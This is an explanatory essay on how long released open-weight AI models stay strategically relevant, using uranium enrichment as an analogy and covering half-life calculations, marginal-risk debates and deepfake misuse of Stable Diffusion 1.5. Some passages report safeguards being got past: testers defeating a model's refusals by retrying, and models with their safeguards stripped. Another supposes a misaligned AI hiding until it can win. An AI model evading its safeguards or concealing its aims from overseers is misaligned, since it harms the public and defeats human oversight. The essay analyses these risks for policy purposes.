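# How long released AI model weights keep mattering as newer models appear

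## Released weights, enriched uranium and what a half-life would measure

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Downloaded copies do not wear out, much as enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any government lasts. But newer AI models soon surpass older ones, which has no equivalent for uranium. A government deciding whether to restrict releases, or how much to worry about a past one, needs some idea of how long a released model keeps mattering.

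Uranium also comes in grades. Reactor fuel and bomb material contain the same isotope at different concentrations, and governments treat them very differently. Open-weight models have mostly trailed the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date, so they may be more like reactor fuel. But the capability level that matters may be fixed, in which case trailing models reach it some months late.

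### What a release hands over

Training adjusts a model's weights over many examples until the model does roughly what its developer wants. The weights are expensive to produce but cost little to copy, and whoever holds them can run the model without repeating the training.

A report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), required by a presidential executive order, describes the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, or merge several models into one. All of this takes far less money and skill than training from scratch, and users can remove safeguards with the same techniques. The developer can no longer see who uses the model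 or control what they do with it. People can run the model on their own computers, which lets a hospital use it without sending patient data to anyone but also lets criminals avoid monitoring.

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, filter them automatically, ban users, repair safeguards that turn out to be weak and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Releasing the weights permanently ends these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks,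 the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A released model is therefore easy to modify but hard to rebuild. The recipient must also find computers to run it on, which is the main practical limit on how far a release spreads. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order to take them down is more likely to work than one against a file on somebody's laptop.

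Developers have tried to withdraw models after releasing them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back online. The release notes still circulate with one of the copies, Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024).

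A slower case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The company Runway removed it in August 2024 from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Runway described this as the planned retirement of unmaintained research code, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had by then identified the model as the most popular one for making explicit images. But the model and hundreds of its derivatives remained on Civitai, another download site, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Someone later put an archival copy back on Hugging Face.

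In both cases the publisher wanted the model gone and had the legal right to delete its own copy. Deleting it made the model slightly harder to find. There seems to be little else a publisher could do, since some developers distribute weights through peer-to-peer networks that no single party controls.

### Grades of uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, the process is slow and costly. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) gives the usual grades:

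| Grade | Share of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% |
| Fuel for a typical power reactor | 3.5 to 5% |
| Low-enriched uranium | below 20% |
| Highly enriched uranium | 20% or more |
| Weapons-grade uranium | about 90% or more |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses 20% as the threshold for highly enriched uranium in *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*. International safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting civilian material to weapons, use the same threshold. Safeguards rules class highly enriched uranium as "direct-use" material, which Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade defines as material that would work in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment.

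The reason for having an enrichment threshold at all is physical. A chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, the critical mass, which rises as enrichment falls. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that at reactor-fuel grade, this mass is impractically large for a deliverable weapon.

The 20% line is not an exact physical threshold, though. DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* says that a device is theoretically possible from about 10% upwards, although it would be harder to design and its yield would be less predictable. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that material just under 20%, which some new reactor designs need, is weapon-usable in larger amounts. In a table that the NRC reproduces, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the quantity at which it can no longer rule out a bomb at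 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched, and at 75 kilograms if it is below 20%. Low-enriched uranium therefore still matters for weapons risk, but less per kilogram of uranium-235. This is partly because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further, an effort that engineers measure in separative work.

None of these grades deteriorates in storage. Uranium-235 has a physical half-life of about 704 million years, the time in which half the atoms in a sample decay, so a stockpile loses roughly one atom in a million over a thousand years. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor-grade material for countries whose supply fails, and its *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU)* states that the material does not deteriorate. A government can dispose of highly enriched uranium by mixing it with natural uranium to make reactor fuel. Released weights cannot be disposed of in a similar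 way because nobody can collect all the copies.

### Three measures of duration

A file of weights does not decay either. If it comes to matter less, the cause must be outside the file: better models, other releases that do the same job, or defences against it. These can develop at quite different speeds.

Writers on AI governance have no standard measure of how long released weights keep mattering. "Strategic half-life" is not an established term, though it would be a natural name for such a measure, and in AI research "half-life" tends to mean something else. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, uses it for the way an AI agent's chance of success falls as its tasks get longer. The three measures below are working definitions for the comparison with uranium.

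The *relative half-life* is the time it takes for a fixed model's capability, as a share of the frontier's, to fall by half on some stated measure. It depends on how fast the leading developers improve their models. It is the natural measure for a contest, such as one between two states or two companies, where the harm comes from being behind.

The *replacement time* is the time until another open-weight model matches the released one. After that, withdrawing the first model would change little, even if withdrawal were possible. This measure suits a regulator who must decide about a single model. NTIA reasons similarly when it asks how much risk a future release would add to the risk from weights that are already public. It also warns that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

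The *danger period* runs from the release until defences make the model's harmful uses ineffective. Newer models do not directly affect it. It is zero if the model can do no serious harm, and it may never end if there is no good defence against a harmful use.

The three differ widely for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Newer models surpassed its quality long ago, and the uploader's note on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive page describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind". It had an open replacement by August 2024 at the latest, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer image model that quickly became popular. Yet *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for the leading version of Flux.

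Their study found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. These variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and many had labels suggesting sexual use. Making a variant takes as few as 20 photographs of the victim, a good consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes. The counts cover Flux and the whole Stable Diffusion family, so they do not measure the harm from version 1.5 alone. The creation of deepfake variants sped up after Flux appeared, and people kept using the older family alongside it, so a model can still do harm after a newer one could replace it.

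AISI found GLM-5.2, a language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be the most capable open-weight model at cyberattack tasks at the time of testing. By mid-October its successor, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight cyber ranking in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so the replacement time was about four months or less. The relative half-life is five or six months by the calculation below. Nobody knows the danger period. AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing highly cyber-capable weights "persistent and irreversible", but this refers to the copies of the weights, and how long the attacks keep working depends on the defenders.

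### Lag and half-life

The catch-up lag, which is easy to confuse with these quantities, is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) computes it by finding, for each leading open release, the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

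A government can use the lag to see how late a capability reaches the public, but not how quickly the release then loses importance relative to frontier models. A release could arrive two years late and fade slowly, or arrive after a month and fade within a year.

Quantifying how released weights fade requires a measure of capability that can meaningfully be divided. The usual candidate is the task horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR takes more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and establishes how long each takes a skilled human, generally by paying people to attempt it. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the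 human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every D months. If it stands at H when a model comes out, then t months later it stands at

H × 2^(t/D).

The released model does not change. If it came out with a catch-up lag of L months, its horizon equals what the frontier's was L months earlier, namely H × 2^(−L/D). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the release's share of the frontier:

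share after t months = 2^(−L/D) × 2^(−t/D).

The first factor is the starting share, which depends on the lag. The second factor describes how that share fades. It halves every D months regardless of the lag, so **the relative half-life equals the frontier's doubling time**.

Mozilla's estimates, which it fitted to METR's data, are a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and a lag of 4.4 months. The starting share is then 2^(−0.8), or about 57%. After a year it is about 13%. To see this in hours, let the frontier's horizon be 12 hours on the day of release, which is about where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stood in early 2026:

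| Months since release | Frontier's horizon | Released model's horizon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 57% |
| 5.5 | 24 hours | 6.9 hours | 29% |
| 12 | 54 hours | 6.9 hours | 13% |
| 24 | 247 hours | 6.9 hours | 3% |

The third column is the same in every row. A model at 13% of the frontier can do everything it could do at 57%, so if some harmful task needs a five-hour horizon, the model is as good at it in the last row as in the first. Uranium's half-life describes how quickly the uranium itself disappears, while the model's half-life describes a ratio that falls only because the frontier advances.

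If the lag were twice as long, at 8.8 months, the release would start at 33% and fall to 7% after a year, but the half-life would still be 5.5 months. A slower doubling time would change both the starting percentage and the half-life. On the original task set of METR (2026), the frontier's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, with the 4.4-month lag, the release would start at 65% and fall to 20% after a year. METR notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the set includes, so the 5.5-month half-life is a rough figure.

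The formula also assumes that nobody improves the released model and that the frontier keeps advancing at the same pace. If the frontier stopped advancing, the share would stop falling and the half-life would be infinite.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

The table has a more basic problem. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contains too few long tasks. Three of the four frontier figures are above 16 hours, so they extrapolate a trend that the tests could reliably measure only up to about the first row.

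Even within the reliable range, the choice of success rate makes a large difference. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *General capability*, the forum essayist Lewis (2026) gives their horizons at a 50% success rate as 293 and 719 minutes, so the older model's horizon was 41% of the newer one's after about three months. At an 80% success rate, Lewis's comparison of the same models on the same tasks implies a share of about 71%. The frontier also moves in jumps, which a smooth doubling time averages over.

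Other measures do not allow a half-life to be calculated at all, because they have no natural zero and so half a score has no meaning. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch chose the scale for convenience, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it says that absolute values mean nothing on their own. Dividing the first score by the second gives 87%, but this is not a measure of relative capability. Epoch could have subtracted 100 from every score without altering anything the index measures, and the same division would then give 60%. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes the same complaint about most arithmetic on benchmark scores.

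Differences on the index are more meaningful than ratios. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. Converting those points into horizons would probably rely on an outdated rate. When Epoch launched the index, it observed that 5 points went roughly with one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, an open model 8 points behind would start at 33% of the frontier rather than 57%. But if the closed frontier gained those 8 points in four months and 5 points still meant a doubling, horizons would be doubling every two and a half months, more than twice as fast as Mozilla's estimate.

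Lewis accepts that the task horizon, unlike the ECI, has a true zero and meaningful multiples, but doubts that it is proportional to capability. If it were, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in a model would appear as exponential growth in its horizon. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better guide to capability, and a released model falls behind by the same amount every 5.5 months instead of losing half its relative capability.

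This objection seems right about capability in general, but it matters less for a narrower use of the number. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of job a model can do has some practical meaning, at least in software. A relative half-life of five or six months is a fair summary of how quickly a released model falls behind newer ones on that one measure. The catch-up lag is measured in months, so it doesn't need a natural zero.

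## The view that a release matters less as newer models appear

Many of the harms that governments fear from AI require an attacker to get past someone's defences, such as a company's network security or a platform's filters against propaganda. How much a model helps the attacker depends on what the defender has, so if defenders always hold newer models than attackers do, an ageing release should help attackers less each year. An old release also adds little once a better model is free to download.

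### Cheaper training and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the leading developers can stay ahead while everyone else gains ground. A developer spends i dollars on computing power for training. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the efficiency of the training algorithm, f_a, determines how good a model those operations produce. The resulting performance is

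p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Reaching a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a set accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both trends apply to the same task, the cost of reaching a fixed level halves about every six and a half months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell at a similar pace, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

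Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model. They illustrate both with a capability X that nobody can yet afford to produce. As training becomes more efficient, a large investor reaches X, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the large investor is far beyond X. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and when those capabilities spread, these spenders may have better models for defense, such as one that finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

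How long the others wait depends on their budgets. At one halving every six and a half months, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would reach X about three and a half years later. The leaders have also been spending more: GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

Publishing the weights removes most of this delay. The basic version of the argument assumes that people can only use models they train themselves, an assumption Pilz and colleagues drop later in the paper. Once a developer publishes a model, an individual who would have waited years has it the same day, and the leaders' advantage over that individual shrinks to the catch-up lag, which is a matter of months. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving weights only to vetted researchers. Their work gives good reason to expect that newer models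 will surpass a released one, but that doesn't justify being relaxed about the release.

They also say that a lead stops helping near a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly more useful. At that point weaker models catch up, and a richer defender's main remaining advantage is running more copies. Some fields may favour attack however large the defender's lead, since even an excellent protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The argument that relative capability matters is strongest where attackers and defenders do similar work and neither is near a ceiling.

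### A six-month lead against takeover

The blogger Scott Alexander applies the leaders' advantage to the possibility that AI systems themselves seize power. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open model. He expects the gap to last, as it has for several years. He argues that if the big companies align their models, so that they reliably do what people intend, but an open model turns out to be dangerous, people will already have had six months of warnings and planning help from the closed models. He expects the defenders to have the advantage even after that.

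If the companies do not manage it, he thinks open models are hardly the main problem. Nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with downloaded weights would not be ruining something the companies had under control. He also points out that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a frontier developer can. In 2016, when he imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and give anybody the abilities of a frontier laboratory, he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open.

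But there is a case in between, where the companies fail to align their models but still contain them by monitoring them and shutting them down when necessary. Publishing a similar model would remove that containment. Six months' warning would help, but the open release would still add a danger that the closed models had not yet caused.

Alexander does not extend the argument to misuse by people, where he relies on governments to react. In his view, the public resists preparing for disasters and then overreacts to the first one. Waiting for a first incident would be fatal with a hostile superintelligence, which would hide until it could win, but criminals would act sooner. Hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects a ban long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on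 Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks an anthrax campaign that kills two people instead of one would be enough to cause panic and a ban.

Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism may be too rare for early attempts to serve as a warning. Suppose that AI-assisted attempts come once every two years on average, and that models go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold within one year. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, so there would probably be no warning. But he argues that better tools would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should get the government's attention.

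A ban could stop later releases, but the model that prompted it would remain available. The argument therefore holds only if the first alarming incident comes from a model whose worst use society can tolerate, and if the government is paying attention to open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models.

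Alexander is neutral about a ban, partly because he thinks campaigning for one now would fail. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but thinks their benefits are large enough that their supporters should get a chance.

### What a release adds

Supporters of open weights often start by asking how much risk a release adds beyond the tools people already have, which researchers call its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing it in six steps. The assessor identifies a threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

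The baseline might be a web search, older software or a closed model. If it is a closed model, the assessor has to check how well its safeguards work rather than assume the model is safe. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study might still be right about the danger, but it could not show on its own that open models had increased it.

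In one of their two worked examples, finding software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose. In the other example, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let unskilled people make them.

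The cybersecurity finding dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs rechecking because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says two closed models tested in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had observed.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, makes a looser version of the comparison without using the term. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but argue that closed models can also leak, enable misuse or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. This last point is a good argument for giving defenders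 capable models but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because a company can give defenders access to a closed model.

Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyber and biological misuse in a separate statement but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

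Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal and supports open weights, uses this comparison in *Responsibility follows control* to test whether a release should be blocked. He argues that a government should block one only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet if people can download an equivalent model from another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that met the first condition, though he expected one eventually.

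*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one such comparison, which OpenAI made before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of troubleshooting and the practical know-how behind biological work, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and two Chinese open models did about as well. By this test the release added little, partly because so much capability was already available. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

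### How small steps add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises risk by no more than 10% over the best open model already available. Ten such releases could multiply the risk by up to 1.1^10, or about 2.6, even though no single approval looked reckless. At one release every four months, this would take a little over three years.

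*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that deciding on an open release by comparing it with the previous one is a "slippery slope". The forum essay *Marginal risk is BS* argues that a developer can stay under any per-release limit on added risk by releasing in smaller steps, without slowing its overall pace. Total risk also grows faster when more developers are releasing models. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

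A commenter on the essay gives a more extreme example, using invented numbers. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first such AI is misaligned. The probability of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third developer's marginal risk is under three percentage points. A developer's marginal risk can therefore be small even when the total risk is one that nobody would accept.

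Companies already use comparisons of this kind. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found references to them in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, on the grounds that keeping their own safeguards strict would then achieve little.

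Williams and colleagues answer that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together, and they doubt all three conditions. Accidents are different, since the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

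OpenAI partly addresses this in its policy by promising to announce any relaxation publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so that companies do not keep weakening safeguards in response to each other. This makes some sense for closed models but offers less protection for open ones, because users can remove the safeguards.

A better reply distinguishes between releases. A release that only matches the available open models adds little to the total, apart from Williams and colleagues' exceptions. The total grows mainly through releases that go further than earlier open models, so a regulator could be strict with those and lenient with the rest. Although the objection shows that comparing each model with the last is a bad way to control a series, it does not show that blocking a copy of something already available would prevent any harm.

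The regulator could also keep an older baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and asks developers to make clear which they use. In the example above, the tenth release is a 10% increase over the ninth but a 160% increase over the starting point. An eleventh release that copied the tenth would also be a 160% increase over the starting point, although stopping it would change almost nothing. A regulator needs the old baseline to judge how dangerous things have become and the current one to judge what a particular decision would change.

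*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against including systems that rivals are expected to build in the baseline, since each company could then excuse its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless too.

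Few developers provide the evidence for either comparison. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluation, and most met none. Even a careful comparison on the day of release can become outdated as users modify the model, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes triggers for retesting.

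### Rules with a moving comparison

Two governments have written laws that treat a model according to how it compares with others available at the time. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The control on weights began at 10^26 training operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold.

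The rule exempted some closed models because there is little point in keeping a model from a foreign buyer who can download a better one. But any developer in the world could loosen the US control by publishing a larger model, however dangerous the newly exempt closed models were. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the rule compared models by counting training operations, so the exemption threshold rose with the size of the largest published model's training run. A very capable open model trained with little compute would have exempted few closed ones.

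The rule hardly operated. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced plans to rescind and replace it, according to Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier agenda entry had described that final rule as rescinding portions of the original.

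The European Union's AI Act compares models with the whole frontier instead of the best open release. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that has them counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Read literally, the definition means that a capability can stop qualifying once newer models surpass it, even if it is still useful to an attacker. Williams and colleagues report that the code of practice accompanying the Act also allows some comparison with open models when a company decides how well to secure its weights, but they find it less clear whether the same applies to safety measures.

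The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold does not move with the frontier, but the level of capability it corresponds to rises over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same level with less computation each year.

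## The view that a dangerous capability stays dangerous

Some attacks do not get harder as AI improves. A released model that can help someone carry out such an attack can still do so after better models appear, however far it falls behind them. People who take this view care about a model's absolute capability, and they expect a dangerous release to stay dangerous until something about the target changes.

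To state this more exactly, let c be the released model's capability at the work an attack involves, and r(t) the level of capability that the attack requires at time t. The model stays useful to the attacker as long as

c ≥ r(t).

The frontier affects this condition only indirectly, when defenders use newer models to raise the requirement r, for example by finding and fixing the software flaws that an attack relies on. This is easier for some targets than others. A company can patch a server within days, but an attack with a virus becomes harder only if somebody protects people with measures such as vaccines or better ventilation. The requirement can also fall, because people write software that makes a model easier to use.

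Uranium bombs fit the same condition. One built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, although later weapons are far more powerful.

### What the argument assumes

The condition covers only capability. It describes a real danger only if people who want to misuse a model can get past its safeguards and are willing to use one that is not the best, and if no one can monitor or withdraw their copies.

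Safeguards rarely last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point to thousands of altered models on Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed every safeguard (*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing. Some developers add few safeguards to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

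Safeguards on closed models can also be defeated. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get past those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix its safeguards for every user at once, whereas an attacker can keep using the original version of an open model after a fixed one is released.

*Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, provides evidence that attackers accept weaker models. The foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images online, says open models trail commercial cloud services by several months but remain "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other that cloud services could identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use these services. These offenders give up quality for privacy,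 which makes sense only if the weaker model is good enough.

### Who holds this view

AISI takes this view of hacking capabilities, though its warning of a "persistent and irreversible" risk applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. It also lists permanence among the benefits of open models, since users get a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw.

Dario Amodei holds a similar view of misuse, though it is only part of his position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the background to his 27 July 2026 statement. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models. Its debut prompted the industry letter defending open weights, and critics accused Anthropic, which had not signed, of trying to protect its closed models from competition.

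In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. The greater of the two fears he describes is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or for repression. This fear concerns relative capability, and he considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights.

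He also fears that powerful models will help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well increase these risks, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights.

Amodei does not think banning American companies from using Chinese open models would help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. China would have to take part, which he thinks is possible because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

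He also rejects the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and fears the reverse in biology. A capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In the notation above, r would stay low for years after an open model had reached it. The statement does not specify which test results should stop a release, which is the hard part of any rule based on absolute capability.

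Open models also weaken defences planned for closed models. Much of Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* relies on measures a company can take only while it controls the model, such as filtering requests and banning users. Even if every closed developer adopted the best safeguards, an equally capable open model released some months later would undo much of the benefit.

Some forecasters reply that closed models will by then be so far ahead that governments or companies can neutralise any threat from open ones. But even with far better models, they would not know who is running what on a private computer. To find out, governments would need to monitor computers around the world, which no country could arrange alone and which could itself be used for repression. The danger may also arrive before closed models are that far ahead. Models can already help people troubleshoot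 laboratory work with viruses, and nobody has a defence of this kind in place.

Even committed supporters of open weights accept part of the argument. Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but he would block one only over mass casualties or comparable harm, not over fraud or ordinary abuse. His standard would not block Stable Diffusion 1.5, although it has one of the longest records of misuse of any open release.

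### Stable Diffusion 1.5 since 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator that could reliably produce nearly photorealistic images. OpenAI kept the weights private, filtered explicit images out of the training data, and checked users' prompts and the generated images. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce the terms.

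In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of individuals, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. At first, people mostly targeted celebrities. Over the following months, hobbyists developed ways to adapt the model to any person from a few photographs, along with interfaces that required no technical skill. These tools let far more people misuse the original weights, which had not changed.

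Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 that October. By June 2023 offenders were using it to make sexual abuse images of children, according to a case study by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that researchers then found hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, who led that work, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions, which would have left them only in what Fortune (2023) called "the darkest corners of the internet".

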